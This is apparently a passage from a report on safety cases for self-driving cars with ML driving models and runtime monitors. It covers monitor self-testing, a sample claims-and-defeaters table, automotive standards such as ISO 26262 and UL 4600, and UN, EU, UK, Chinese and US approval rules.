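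A broken monitor is easy to overlook because it raises no alarms, just like a working one when nothing is wrong. If monitors fail once in 10,000 hours and a workshop tests them every 200 hours, a failed one stays in service for 100 hours on average. That alone makes the monitor unavailable 1% of the time.

The car can test its monitor frequently by feeding it recordings that should raise an alarm, just as it can test the driving model with known inputs. With a test every minute, the monitor would have an undetected failure less than a millionth of the time. The recordings should include faults that only just exceed the alarm threshold, because a monitor that has lost sensitivity may still catch obvious faults.

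### A short safety case

A safety case, as Hodge and colleagues describe it, consists of documented evidence and a structured chain of arguments, and applies only to the conditions the developer has specified. The example below is for an imaginary robotaxi that drives in one town at up to 50 km/h. For each claim, the last column gives an observation that would defeat it.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
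|---|---|---|
| The car has fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads | The claims below, and complete crash and mileage records | The upper limit on its crash rate rises above the human rate |
| It drives only with the approved model | Signatures, repeated hashes, remote attestation | A car drives on with an unapproved hash |
| The monitor detects dangerous failures in time | Reserved faults for each entry point, tested with the current model | A kind of dangerous failure that raises no alarm |
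| The fallback prevents the crash | Closed-loop and track tests | A crash after a timely alarm |
| The monitor prevents more harm than it causes | False alarms per hour, and drills with many cars stopping | Needless stops cause more injuries than the case allows |
| The car notices when its monitor fails | A test input every minute | A trip completed with a dead monitor |
| Model and monitor have no important cause of failure in common | Separate sensors, provenance records, the corrupted-batch test | One bad batch in both training histories |
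| Traffic servers can identify suspect reports | Tests with a copy of the server | A server relies on an unmarked report from a car with an active alarm |
| Corrupted records stay out of training | Quarantine, provenance records, recall drills | A record from a car with a failed check in a training set |

An assessor should begin with the last column and ask who would notice each observation. For example, if vehicles upload data only when an alarm goes off, nobody would see the observation that defeats the claim about detection, so the absence of such reports would not be evidence for the claim.

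The developer should decide in advance how to respond when an observation undermines a claim in the safety case. Hodge and colleagues call for monitoring that logs any violation that would invalidate the safety case, and for an update strategy that sets out the immediate response, an assessment of the impact and the steps to correct the problem. If a monitor stops working, the immediate response might be to end the trip. If the driving model and its monitor were both trained on the same bad batch of data, it might be to return the whole fleet to an earlier model and monitor.

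Deciding whether a failure defeats a claim sometimes takes judgement. If the developer claims 99% coverage and the monitor misses one dangerous failure on the road, the claim may still be true. But if the tests never included that kind of failure, the evidence for the claim is much weaker.

### What the standards ask of monitors and data

Five documents cover different parts of the safety case for a monitored vehicle. ISO 26262 applies when radiation flips a bit in the driving model, and ISO/SAE 21434 applies when an intruder flips it. ISO 21448 applies when an intact model cannot handle fog, and ISO/PAS 8800 applies when the model's training data contains false labels. UL 4600 calls for an argument that covers all of these problems.

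| Standard and edition | Source of danger | What it asks of monitors | What it asks of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | Detect faults and reach a safe state within a set time | Control of configuration and calibration data |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Limits of a system that works as designed, and foreseeable misuse | Watch for new dangerous situations after release | Test scenarios for known dangers and a search for unknown ones |
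| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Errors and limits of AI components | Safety measures for the AI while it operates | Safety requirements for datasets throughout their life |
| UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) | Any danger from an autonomous product | Indicators that show when a claim in the safety case no longer holds | Evidence that development and field data are sound |
| ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) | Deliberate attacks | Continual monitoring for threats and weaknesses | Protection for data that an attack could put at risk |

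*Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from MISRA, which publishes vehicle software guidelines, notes that ISO 26262 also requires a safety case argument. That argument is narrower than in UL 4600 because ISO 26262 covers malfunctions but not poor decisions by a model that is working.

At its highest integrity level, ISO 26262 also expects the design to protect against at least 99% of the random hardware faults that could directly violate a safety goal, with faults weighted by how often they occur. This percentage does not measure the share of accidents prevented. A computer can meet the target while its monitor misses most of the driving model's wrong decisions, because those are not hardware faults.

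The five standards focus on the vehicle. ISO/SAE 21434 covers a car's systems and their interfaces, but not the traffic server it connects to. A developer who meets all five can therefore have a weak argument about traffic reports unless the safety case makes explicit claims about them.

### Approval rules

The UN regulation on automated driving, No. 185, is close to taking effect, but countries can still object until the end of January 2027. A UN vehicle forum voted for it on 24 June 2026. According to the formal notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026), it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, and it enters into force on the day of its adoption.

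The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum adopted the same rules under two agreements, one from 1958 and one from 1998. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle produced in one participating country can be sold in the others without further controls. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which does not include this mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start adopting some or all of the rules into its own law, or to explain in writing why it cannot.

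UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that an automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human. The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, credible tests, monitoring in service and data storage in the vehicle. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that the manufacturer must also submit a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists amendments that call for manufacturers to document the limits of their simulation tools and describe how the system responds to failures, including its fallback and any redundant or diverse systems.

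Because automated driving systems are so complex, the European Union's 2022 regulation, published in its law database EUR-Lex, requires manufacturers to supplement tests with documented evidence that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. The regulation also sets criteria for judging simulation results. In 2024, DG GROW, the European Commission's department for industry, planned to extend approval from small production series to unlimited ones, starting with automated parking.

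Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which is not yet fully in force, requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a mandatory Chinese standard, GB 44721:2026, will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

The United States has no equivalent approval and is considering a different kind of rule. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles, with tests to measure them. Officials want to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The government's agenda set October 2026 for a first request for comments, but Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a review of the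 agency's work dated 19 November, does not mention one. In June, NHTSA withdrew its proposal for a voluntary safety and transparency programme for automated vehicles, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

### Prescribed tests or the developer's own argument

The American plan and the UN rules differ on who decides what counts as evidence. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, told Bloomberg that a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". In the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese delegate explains that the UN rules rely more on the safety case, safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

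Prescribed tests let a regulator compare manufacturers, let an outsider repeat the result, and limit a company's freedom to choose flattering evidence. For example, according to CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026), NHTSA's tests of automatic emergency braking on 2025 models showed that the systems struggle at high speeds and in low light. NHTSA responded by proposing to postpone its braking standard from 2029 to 2031, which shows how slowly such rules can take effect.

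A prescribed test can also fail to test the monitor. NHTSA's proposed brake rule for cars without pedals would measure stopping distance from the moment the system sends the braking command. That is reasonable for testing brakes, but a car whose monitor takes five seconds to send the command would get the same result as one that takes half a second. Tests of driving competence have a similar gap, because a car with a sound model may pass them all without its monitor ever having to act.

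The argument for a developer's own safety case is that vehicles fail in different ways. A test for lidar faults is irrelevant to a car that has only cameras, and no fixed list will include every fault a new kind of model introduces. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal to make clear that each case must fit its system and that assessors should judge it on its merits. AAMVA (2026), the association of American motor vehicle administrators, also prefers performance requirements to detailed prescriptions.

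But the developer chooses the claims, runs most of the tests and knows far more about the system than the auditor. An auditor could easily accept the coverage formula, because the arithmetic is correct and the mistake is in the source of the coverage figure. Mutual recognition makes a weak audit more harmful, because a car approved by one weak auditor can be sold in many countries.

Prescribed tests and safety arguments suit different claims. Whatever its design, a car must respond safely when its model's weights change, detect a failed monitor, reject a stale command and mark its suspect reports. Regulators can prescribe tests for these requirements without dictating how the car passes them. Claims about coverage, common-cause failures and the choice of fallback depend on the design, so they need an argument. Even for these claims, the auditor should choose some of the faults to inject,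 keep them secret until the test, and inject them again after each major update.
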